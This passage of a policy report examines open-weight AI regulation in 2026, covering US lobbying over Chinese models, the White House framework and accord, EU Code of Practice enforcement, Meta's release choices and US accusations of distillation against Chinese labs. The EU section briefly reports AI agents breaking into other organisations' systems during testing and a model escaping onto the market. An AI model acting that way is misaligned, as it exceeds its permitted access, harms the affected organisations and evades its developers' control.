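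The start-ups responded first. On 22 July, the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios, asking them to use targeted safeguards rather than cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) counts 179 start-ups behind the letter, while The Indian Express puts the number above 200. The higher figure may refer to the whole association, which also includes investors.

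Suhail Doshi, founder of the start-up Particle, predicted that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business and force the rest to pay Anthropic. His number is a guess, and some companies could have switched to American open models. But Axios described powerful American alternatives as limited at best, and even well-known firms depended on Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged building its latest product on a Moonshot model, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

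Microsoft, Nvidia and 23 other organisations published their own letter on 24 July, a week after Kimi K3 was released. Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter defended open weights in general and mentioned neither China nor Moonshot.

That made the letter easy to sign, since a company could support American open models and still want curbs on Chinese ones. OpenAI and Google signed it the following weekend. Yet the New York Times reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said on 23 July that he did not support a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). He also told reporters that he had not discussed one with the administration, though his colleagues may have.

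The list of signatories eventually grew to more than 270, including Amazon and the French company Mistral. Neither Anthropic nor any of the leading Chinese labs is on it. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic does not call for a categorical ban on open weights, but it wants tighter limits on China's access to chips, a response to distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

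Much of the campaign took place in private. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked out their case through messages, phone calls and video conferences, according to the New York Times. They feared that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public, would persuade the White House to protect their market position. On 28 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the case for open weights to the Democratic senators Mark Warner and Adam Schiff and the Republican Ted Cruz.

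Republican senator Tom Cotton proposed a compromise the next day. He wanted to extend existing federal bans on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and stop government contractors from using them, but also to "actively nurture" open AI in the United States, according to a letter from his office.

### What the August framework left out

The administration had finished the testing framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and presented it to companies at the White House the next day. It did not publish the text. News reports based on anonymous sources then gave three different accounts of how the framework treated open models.

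The White House's AI framework exempted open models made by American companies from government review, according to Ramkumar (2026) in The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Bloomberg emphasised that Chinese open models would be spared US tests, as in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) wrote in POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework did not apply to open models at all.

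These reports are compatible. According to Ramkumar, the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills. It therefore excludes all open models, whether American or Chinese, and presumably closed Chinese models too. Calling these models "exempt" is slightly misleading, because testing is voluntary even for the models the framework covers.

Including Chinese labs would have made little sense anyway. The framework relies on companies wanting the American government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that China doesn't care about that (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, described limits on the use of Chinese models as a separate fight about access and procurement. So the August decision did not settle whether the government would act against Kimi K3.

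Some uncertainty remains about American models. Axios reports a clause under which nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once they have been released. Read narrowly, the clause does not cover models that have not yet been released. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, says that open models might face review later if their capabilities leap forward. Outsiders can't check either point. UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用* reports that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the administration for revealing the framework to only a few companies.

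Leaving out open models is hard to defend on safety grounds alone, because a developer can't withdraw published weights if a problem turns up in later testing. The omission did less harm in August 2026 than it might later, because American and British government testers had just found that Kimi K3 was well below the best closed models in cyber skills.

Some companies also release the same model in both closed and open-weight form, as Meta planned to do with Muse Spark 1.2. The government could test the closed version if its hacking capabilities were strong enough, although Ramkumar's sources doubted that Meta's models would qualify. The framework as reported would not call for a second test before the company released the weights.

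### Did the campaign change the outcome?

The companies got what they wanted on restrictions, but there is little sign that they got the public investment they asked for.

| Demand | Who made it | Position in early August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No broad ban on Chinese open models | Start-ups | No ban, though sanctions remained possible |
| No premature restrictions on open models | Microsoft, Nvidia and others | No new restrictions, and no place in the testing framework |
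| No confusion of ordinary distillation with theft | Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Kratsios had made the same distinction on 22 July |
| More computing power for start-ups and researchers | Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Not part of the framework, as reported |
| Public investment in shared datasets and testing tools | Microsoft, Nvidia and others | Not part of the framework, as reported |

The best evidence that the campaign mattered is the New York Times report, which drew on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. It describes senior officials considering severe measures, an outcry from Silicon Valley, and then a shift towards making American models more competitive. The campaign may have mattered less than this account suggests, because people in the industry have reason to exaggerate their influence. Officials had also considered similar measures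 in 2025 and dropped them without any public campaign on this scale.

However, Sriram Krishnan, one of the advisers who had argued against those measures, had since left the White House, and national security officials had become more vocal. Outside pressure from the companies may have replaced the internal pressure from Krishnan and his allies.

Sacks's own influence is the main rival explanation. He had opposed restrictions long before July and, much like the start-ups, argued that closed labs wanted to eliminate their competitors. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Axios after the August meeting that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. But Sacks and the companies reinforced each other. Sacks could cite the signatories as evidence that most of the industry agreed with him, and the companies had an ally who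 could speak to the president.

The timing suggests that the letter of 24 July did not create the administration's support for open models. Two days earlier, Kratsios condemned covert distillation but said in the same post that legitimate distillation played a vital role in open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as already defending open development that week while accusing Chinese companies of theft. Most signatories joined the letter after that.

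The tests of Kimi K3 also made concerns about the model seem less urgent. On 23 July Lutnick played down its abilities, saying his department had found it weaker than leading American models on important benchmarks. Sacks agreed and called for an end to the "Kimi Panic".

Diplomacy may have delayed action against Chinese companies. Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Washington in September, and industry officials told the New York Times that they didn't expect tough measures before then. Chan had suggested in April that Trump might not want to upset Xi. The summit could explain a pause on sanctions, but not why the framework left out Nvidia's and Meta's open models.

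Practical difficulties partly explain why the framework excluded open models. Models that were already public could no longer be tested before release, and Chinese labs had no reason to volunteer new ones. But excluding American companies' unpublished open models was a choice, because those companies could have taken part as easily as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Comparing drafts would give more evidence of what caused that choice. The White House had shared a draft with leading labs by 27 July, in the middle of the campaign. If that draft covered open models and the final version did not, the campaign would deserve a good deal of credit. If neither version covered them, officials had probably made up their minds earlier. Without the drafts, it is reasonable to think that the companies influenced policy on Chinese models, where officials were split, and had less influence on American models, where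 officials mostly agreed.

### Federal measures in the autumn

The administration's support for open models had limits. On 20 August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House had left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security. The omission restricts nobody, but inclusion might have helped developers argue for public money.

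In Congress, the Republican representative Gabe Evans offered open-weight developers more direct help. His Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, would direct the Commerce Department to find and address barriers to the use of American open models, according to his office's *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill was introduced in the House on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* (2026), and passed a subcommittee of the Energy and Commerce Committee on 1 September.

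The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for risks such as data leaks, censorship, weak safeguards, and help with chemical or biological weapons. It would then compare their cost, performance and adoption with those of American open models and publish the results. Evans' summary includes no duties for developers of open models, so the bill would mainly promote their models and give them some useful market research.

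Only models that "U.S. persons" develop and make available would qualify, and the bill excludes models from covered nations or entities they control. Mistral's own models would not qualify, although France is an ally. An American start-up's fine-tuned version of Kimi K3 would be harder to classify, because Moonshot would have developed most of the model and the start-up only the changes. The department would have to decide whose model it was. H.R. 10152 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

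The White House continued to rely on voluntary promises, chiefly the accord that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Only these six companies made commitments, although the accord's opening, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the controls do not appear to apply to the wider industry.

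The accord makes no exception for the open-weight models that some of its signatories publish. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes controls and audits that Nvidia could apply to an open model before release. But Nvidia could not keep the promise to monitor a deployed model when copies run on other people's machines, or guarantee that those copies never break into a system. Nvidia might also argue that a particular open model is too weak to count as a frontier model, a term the commitments do not define.

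Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates, and Elon Musk's SpaceX replaced xAI on the list. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. Checking how a company tested a model before publishing it would be an auditor's most useful task for open weights, but the announced commitments don't specifically require this.

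The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, is a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that the group will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. The group is also studying how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. This could matter a great deal to open-weight developers if it concludes that they are responsible for what other people's derivatives of their models do.

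| Measure | Does it cover open-weight developers? | Is it binding on them? |
|---|---|---|
| August testing framework | No, only closed American models | No, it is voluntary |
| H.R. 10152 | Yes, it would promote American open models | No duties, and it is not yet law |
| White House accord | Only those that signed, such as Meta and Nvidia | No, there is no legal penalty |
| Auditors by 31 December | The same signatories | No, this is part of the accord |
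| Super Intelligence Force | Perhaps, if it makes recommendations on liability | No, it coordinates and advises |

### What the Democratic majorities may change

From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Their majorities will let them choose which bills get hearings and subpoena companies and officials. They could use those powers to obtain the August framework and its drafts, or to ask the accord's signatories what their auditors found.

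Passing a law will be harder. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A few Republicans already support stricter rules. One of them, Nathaniel Moran, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act and now helps lead a cross-party caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members.

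Democrats have not taken a unified position on open weights. In August, Sen. Schiff's office published the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), in which senators complained that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was making Chinese open-weight models more attractive to customers. The letter also warned that frontier models could help hackers and foreign spies. The senators seem to have wanted steadier rules for American developers more than an exemption for open models. Schiff heard Huang's case for open weights in July but still proposed a licensing system, the MONITOR Act, in December.

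The election may affect open-weight developers sooner through state laws than through federal ones. Democrats won full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships, and Lau and colleagues think states may act before Congress does. Trump cannot veto a state law, and the main binding American rules on open releases have so far come from states such as California.

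## When do developers sign, refuse, withhold or close?

Once a rule is in force, an open-weight developer can follow the regulator's preferred way of complying, comply in its own way, keep a model out of the region, or stop publishing the weights of its best models. European regulation clearly affected where Meta offered some of its Llama models, and the company said so at the time. There is much less evidence that regulation made any developer close a model. Meta kept its new flagship closed in April 2026, then published the weights of a later version in October. Competition and customer demand explain both decisions better than any change in the law.

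### Signing the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice is the EU's voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The safety chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. A company can sign part of the Code, and xAI, which has published the weights of some Grok models, signed only the safety chapter.

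The Code makes some allowances for what open-weight developers can't do. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because misuse is hard to monitor after an open release, the Code encourages these developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model. A closed developer has to forbid copyright infringement in its terms of use, but an open-source developer only has to warn against it in the documentation. The duty to protect a model's weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.

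The safety chapter is more demanding. It requires safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model, so trained refusals might not be enough for an open release. The chapter also exempts developers from the security duties for models less capable than one whose weights are already public, which means one company's open release can reduce what other companies have to do.

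Mistral had reportedly committed to the Code by late July 2025, but Özcan and colleagues don't say why. Earlier that month, its chief executive had signed a letter from European companies (about fifty, according to ActuIA's *AI Act*) asking for a two-year delay, so the reason was not enthusiasm for the EU's timetable. When the Commission kept to its dates, Mistral had to comply in some way because it could hardly leave its home market. It also sells to banks and governments, which probably want proof that their suppliers obey the law.

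Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. In his short statement, Kaplan also cited the companies' letter but did not mention open weights or say which measures went too far. Mistral shared Meta's complaint about the law but signed the Code.

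Meta also had little need for the Code in July 2025. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and this covers every Llama model up to Llama 4. Meta did not introduce another major model until April 2026.

### What refusal costs

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all its duties under the Act. It has to show in some other way that it meets them, which usually takes more work, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real GPAI Deadline*. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission can count a signatory's commitments in its favour when setting a fine.

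Meta rejected the Code but has done at least some of the work of complying with the Act. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) describes the data used to train Muse Spark, as the Act requires, and names the company's Irish subsidiary as the provider.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Technical discussions are its AI Office's "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these don't work, the office can demand information, test a model, require changes or impose a fine.

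The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal discussions. The Commission apparently chose these companies because of those two omissions, not because they had refused to sign the Code. It hasn't named them, so outsiders can't tell how many publish weights.

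Signing has not protected companies from scrutiny either. The best-known inquiry concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during tests but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

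In December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission might begin formal proceedings that month or in January. Until then, the Commission had only asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information.

No known case yet shows what the Commission will accept from an open-weight developer. Questions about monitoring will be the difficult ones, because developers have nothing to report about private copies. The Code makes allowance for this difficulty, so signatories can give an answer that the Commission has already accepted in principle. This may be the main practical benefit of signing.

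### Withholding models from Europe

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would release a multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, but not in the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The policy for Llama 3.2, released that September, denied a licence for the multimodal versions to people living in the EU and companies based there. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* records that Hugging Face's pages for these models also blocked downloads from the EU.

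The clause remained in later policies. It made no difference to Llama 3.3, whose only model was text-only. Meta's account confirmed this when ptrdvn asked about it in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* Llama 4 had the same clause, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, but all the Llama 4 models Meta released were multimodal, so European companies had no licence to build on any of them.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that the exclusion still let an American company build a product on the model and sell it in the EU, and even have staff in an EU office do the work. A German start-up could not build the same product, although its employees could use the American one. Such an exclusion does little to protect Europeans from a dangerous model, so it makes more sense as an attempt to limit Meta's own legal exposure.

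Meta seems to have been more worried about the EU's privacy law than the AI Act. In June 2024, at the Irish data regulator's request, it paused its plans to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. ITPro noted that Britain would get the multimodal models despite having similar data protection law, but the British and EU regulators behaved differently. Meta resumed its training plans in Britain in September 2024, and in the EU only in May 2025, a month after it released Llama 4.

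Meta's later conduct fits this explanation. It put Muse Spark, which is also multimodal, on the EU market on launch day in April 2026. In July it deleted the API term that banned multimodal access from the EU, according to ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026). The AI Act's duties for new models had been in force for months by then, so those duties alone evidently didn't keep Meta's multimodal models out. Meta also had no obvious commercial motive for originally turning away European developers.

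The Commission's guidelines have since given developers another reason to exclude the EU. If a developer clearly rules out use of its model there, another company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider and takes on the legal duties. Meta's clause might not be clear enough to have this effect, because it expressly let Europeans use products containing the models.

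### How an exemption changes what a company releases

In the game-theoretic model by Qiu and colleagues, a developer pays a compliance cost if its AI model's openness, scored from 0 to 1, is below the regulator's threshold. A second company fine-tunes the AI model for a particular use, such as medicine. The two companies first agree on how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the AI model, and the second company decides how much to improve it. Fine-tuning is cheaper when the AI model is more open.

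In the researchers' numerical example, the developer starts with a weak model whose performance is 0.1. The regulator sets the threshold at 0.6 and the compliance cost at 0.05. All the amounts are in arbitrary units.

| Outcome | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | About 0 | 0.6 |
| Performance after fine-tuning | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's gain | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Fine-tuning company's gain | 0.048 | 0.109 |

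The developer gains from a rule that could impose a cost on it because the rule makes its promise to open the model believable. Under the rule, the companies agree on a split that would give the developer 97% of the revenue from a closed model but about 39% at an openness of 0.6. Without the rule, the fine-tuning company would be foolish to accept this split, because the developer could keep the model closed and earn 0.092. The compliance cost reduces the developer's earnings from a closed model to 0.042, which is less than the 0.058 it earns by opening the model. The fine-tuning company can then expect an open model, so it accepts the split and invests in improvements, and both companies do better.

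At this split, any compliance cost above about 0.035 would have the same effect. Qiu and colleagues also give a general formula for the cost at which the developer is indifferent:

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here θ is the threshold, δ is the developer's agreed share, α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after fine-tuning, ε is the benefit to the developer's reputation from openness, and c is the cost of hosting. A higher threshold or a larger share of closed revenue raises the penalty needed to make the developer open the model, while a larger benefit to its reputation lowers it. But the formula assumes that final performance is the same whether or not the developer opens the model. In the example, where openness nearly triples performance, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.20, four times what the researchers' own calculation shows to be enough. The formula is therefore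 more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the penalty needed than for deciding how large the penalty should be.

The result changes for a strong model. If performance started at 1 instead of 0.1 and nothing else changed, the developer would lose money by opening the model to 0.6, however the companies split the revenue, so it would keep the model closed and pay the 0.05. This is partly because the equations make the cost of an open release rise in proportion to performance, which is plausible for safety work but not for writing documentation. If the threshold and the compliance cost are both very high, the developer doesn't release the model at all, which Qiu and colleagues consider the worst outcome because nobody gains anything.

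The EU's exemption gives developers a reason to choose an open licence only for smaller models, because it doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Next Web made much the same point about Meta in September 2026, writing that the licence would affect the paperwork more than the obligations. If the exemption matters, one would expect companies to put permissive licences on their small models and to decide about their best models on other grounds.

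### Meta's move from Llama to Muse

Meta's recent releases roughly fit that expectation.

| Date | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open weights, but no licence for EU-based developers |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision on the weights |
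| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, with limits on commercial use |

Mark Zuckerberg had warned in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence. When Meta later launched Muse Spark as a closed model, he promised that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

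Safety may have contributed to the decision, because users with the weights could have removed some of the safeguards that made Muse Spark's risk acceptable to Meta. But Meta was also under strong commercial pressure. Investors wanted proof that the industry's spending on AI would pay off, and Meta had hired Alexandr Wang to lead its AI work in a deal worth $14.3 billion, as Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* recounts. The Llama models had earned little direct revenue and received a lukewarm response. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as behind its rivals in coding, so Meta was not simply protecting a lead.

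Regulation is a weak explanation for the closure. No new law in April 2026 treated an open release more harshly than a closed one. California's SB 53 and the EU's duties for models with systemic risk applied to both. A closed model would be easier to withdraw if the European Commission ordered a recall, but Meta did not give this as a reason.

Four months later, Meta released Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay supporting American open models and criticising US restrictions that benefit foreign labs (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives commercial reasons: the cost of running AI had surged, and businesses wanted more control over their models.

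Meta's announcement on 10 August came six days after the White House told companies that its testing framework would leave out open-weight models. That decision may have reassured Meta, though Meta must have trained Glimmer before then. Meta also returned to open weights eight days after the Commission gained its power to impose fines, which suggests that European enforcement was not driving its strategy.

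According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled Muse Glimmer, a small model with 30 billion weights, from Muse Spark. It is multimodal, but its Apache 2.0 licence doesn't exclude Europeans. It probably qualifies for the EU's open-source exemption, unlike the Llama models. This release fits the economic model best, but it is weak evidence that the exemption influenced Meta, because a company that wants programmers to adopt a small model has good reason to use a familiar, permissive licence even without the exemption.

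On the day it released Glimmer, Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. It published them more than nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms they are the same model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks, and that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's framework. This training may account for some of the delay. Meta published a model card with the weights but promised the full evaluation report for later, so outsiders could download the model before they could read Meta's full case for releasing it.

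Meta's model has 816 billion weights, and its licence lets many developers, but not all, use it for free. Those commercial limits probably rule out the EU exemption. If Meta could have qualified without them, it evidently cared more about being able to charge some users than about reducing its paperwork.

Meta also withheld its strongest models, Muse Wonder, which are available only through its API, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Muse Spark Open did better than Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a test of choosing and using tools, but it scored 76.4 to Kimi K3's 85 on a coding test, so customers who wanted an open model for coding could already get a better one from a competitor. Publishing Muse Spark Open probably cost Meta few sales, while publishing Muse Wonder might have cost it many more.

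### Alibaba and Mistral

Alibaba had also released the weights of smaller Qwen models while keeping its flagship Max models closed. It began this well before the Chinese government considered limits on open releases, and it sells access to the Max models through its cloud business, so the original motive was probably commercial. On 19 July 2026 it previewed Qwen3.8-Max and promised to publish the weights, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 three days earlier, which suggests that Alibaba was responding to a competitor.

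The Chinese government had sent mixed signals about open models. Two days before Alibaba's announcement, President Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source AI. But according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters had reported on 8 July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected China to let companies release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones, and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described draft Chinese export controls as a possible turn away from open weights. If the government adopts such controls, Alibaba may keep a future model closed to comply with them rather than for commercial reasons.

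Mistral, Europe's best-known open-weight developer, has moved towards more open releases, unlike Meta. It kept Mistral Large closed in February 2024, when its partnership with Microsoft gave it a way to sell access. That July it published the weights of Mistral Large 2, but only under a research licence, so businesses still had to pay. In December 2025 it released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. By then Mistral had signed the Code and the EU's duties for new models had applied for four months, so European regulation did not stop it from releasing a flagship model on more generous terms.

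## How do Chinese open-weight developers respond?

Chinese developers have continued to publish capable models under pressure from both the US and Chinese governments. US officials accuse them of copying American models and using restricted chips, and have threatened sanctions and bans. Most of the reported replies come from Chinese officials, not the companies. Many American companies still use the models because they are cheap and good enough. In China, developers have to test their models for political content, and in October 2026 the government proposed export controls on the most advanced ones. The draft would still allow companies to publish weights, under a licence that the government promises to grant automatically.

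### What the United States accuses them of

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the labs got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of other customers.

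| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What it mainly wanted | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | Request data that matched senior staff's public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request data, and timing that matched its product plans |

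DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges. In some requests, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, and in others it asked for versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass Chinese censorship. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

These details make the accusation fairly convincing, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic's post does not include the account records. Anthropic also competes with these labs and used the post to argue for controls on chip exports. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the exchanges improved anyone's model.

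The US government made similar claims in April. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* (2026).

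In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. He said the company had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. According to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*, he also alleged that Moonshot probably trained its models on servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US rules keep out of China. Moonshot allegedly bought some of these servers and used others in Thailand.

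Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the distillation claim. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* mentions a screenshot in which Kimi K3 called itself Claude, and an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that found a significant share of such answers. These answers are a little evidence of distillation, but a model can also pick up Claude's name from AI-written text on the web.

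Anthropic sold access to Fable for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had some other access, it had less than three weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. Those answers might have improved the final stages of training, but they can't explain most of the model.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory lists the American models each company targeted and how the company disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, CyberScoop reports. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*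 (2026) puts the total distilled at billions of tokens since 2024 and says the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

Billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Even ten billion would be less than 0.1% of the total. The agencies could still be right, because a developer can teach a skill such as coding with a small set of excellent answers late in training. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for further training of an Alibaba model. The project is one of many in a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, republished by NDTV as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

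Reuters also notes that distillation is not illegal and can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, but violating those terms is not the same as breaking the law. The US companies' best legal complaint may therefore be about the fake accounts.

### The penalties Washington has threatened

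| Measure | Whom it would mainly restrict | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Companies that supply the listed developer | Z.ai is already on it, and officials have threatened to add others |
| Financial sanctions | Companies that do business with the developer | Threatened in July |
| Bans on government use | Agencies, and perhaps their contractors | The Defense Department and other agencies already have them |
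| Supply-chain or emergency order | Private users | A possibility that analysts have discussed |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also suggested pressuring companies that use Chinese AI, adding "You can't use counterfeit goods", according to OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook*. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an industry analyst who thought a president could restrict private use through emergency economic powers or technology supply chain rules.

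Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has kept publishing weights despite being on the US Entity List, which may make chips harder to get. US government testers judged one of its 2026 models the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Being listed evidently doesn't stop a company from finding American customers either, since Z.ai's products are available through American cloud services such as Amazon's, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

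### What the companies and Chinese officials replied

China's embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In July, embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called the claims about Moonshot "entirely unfounded".

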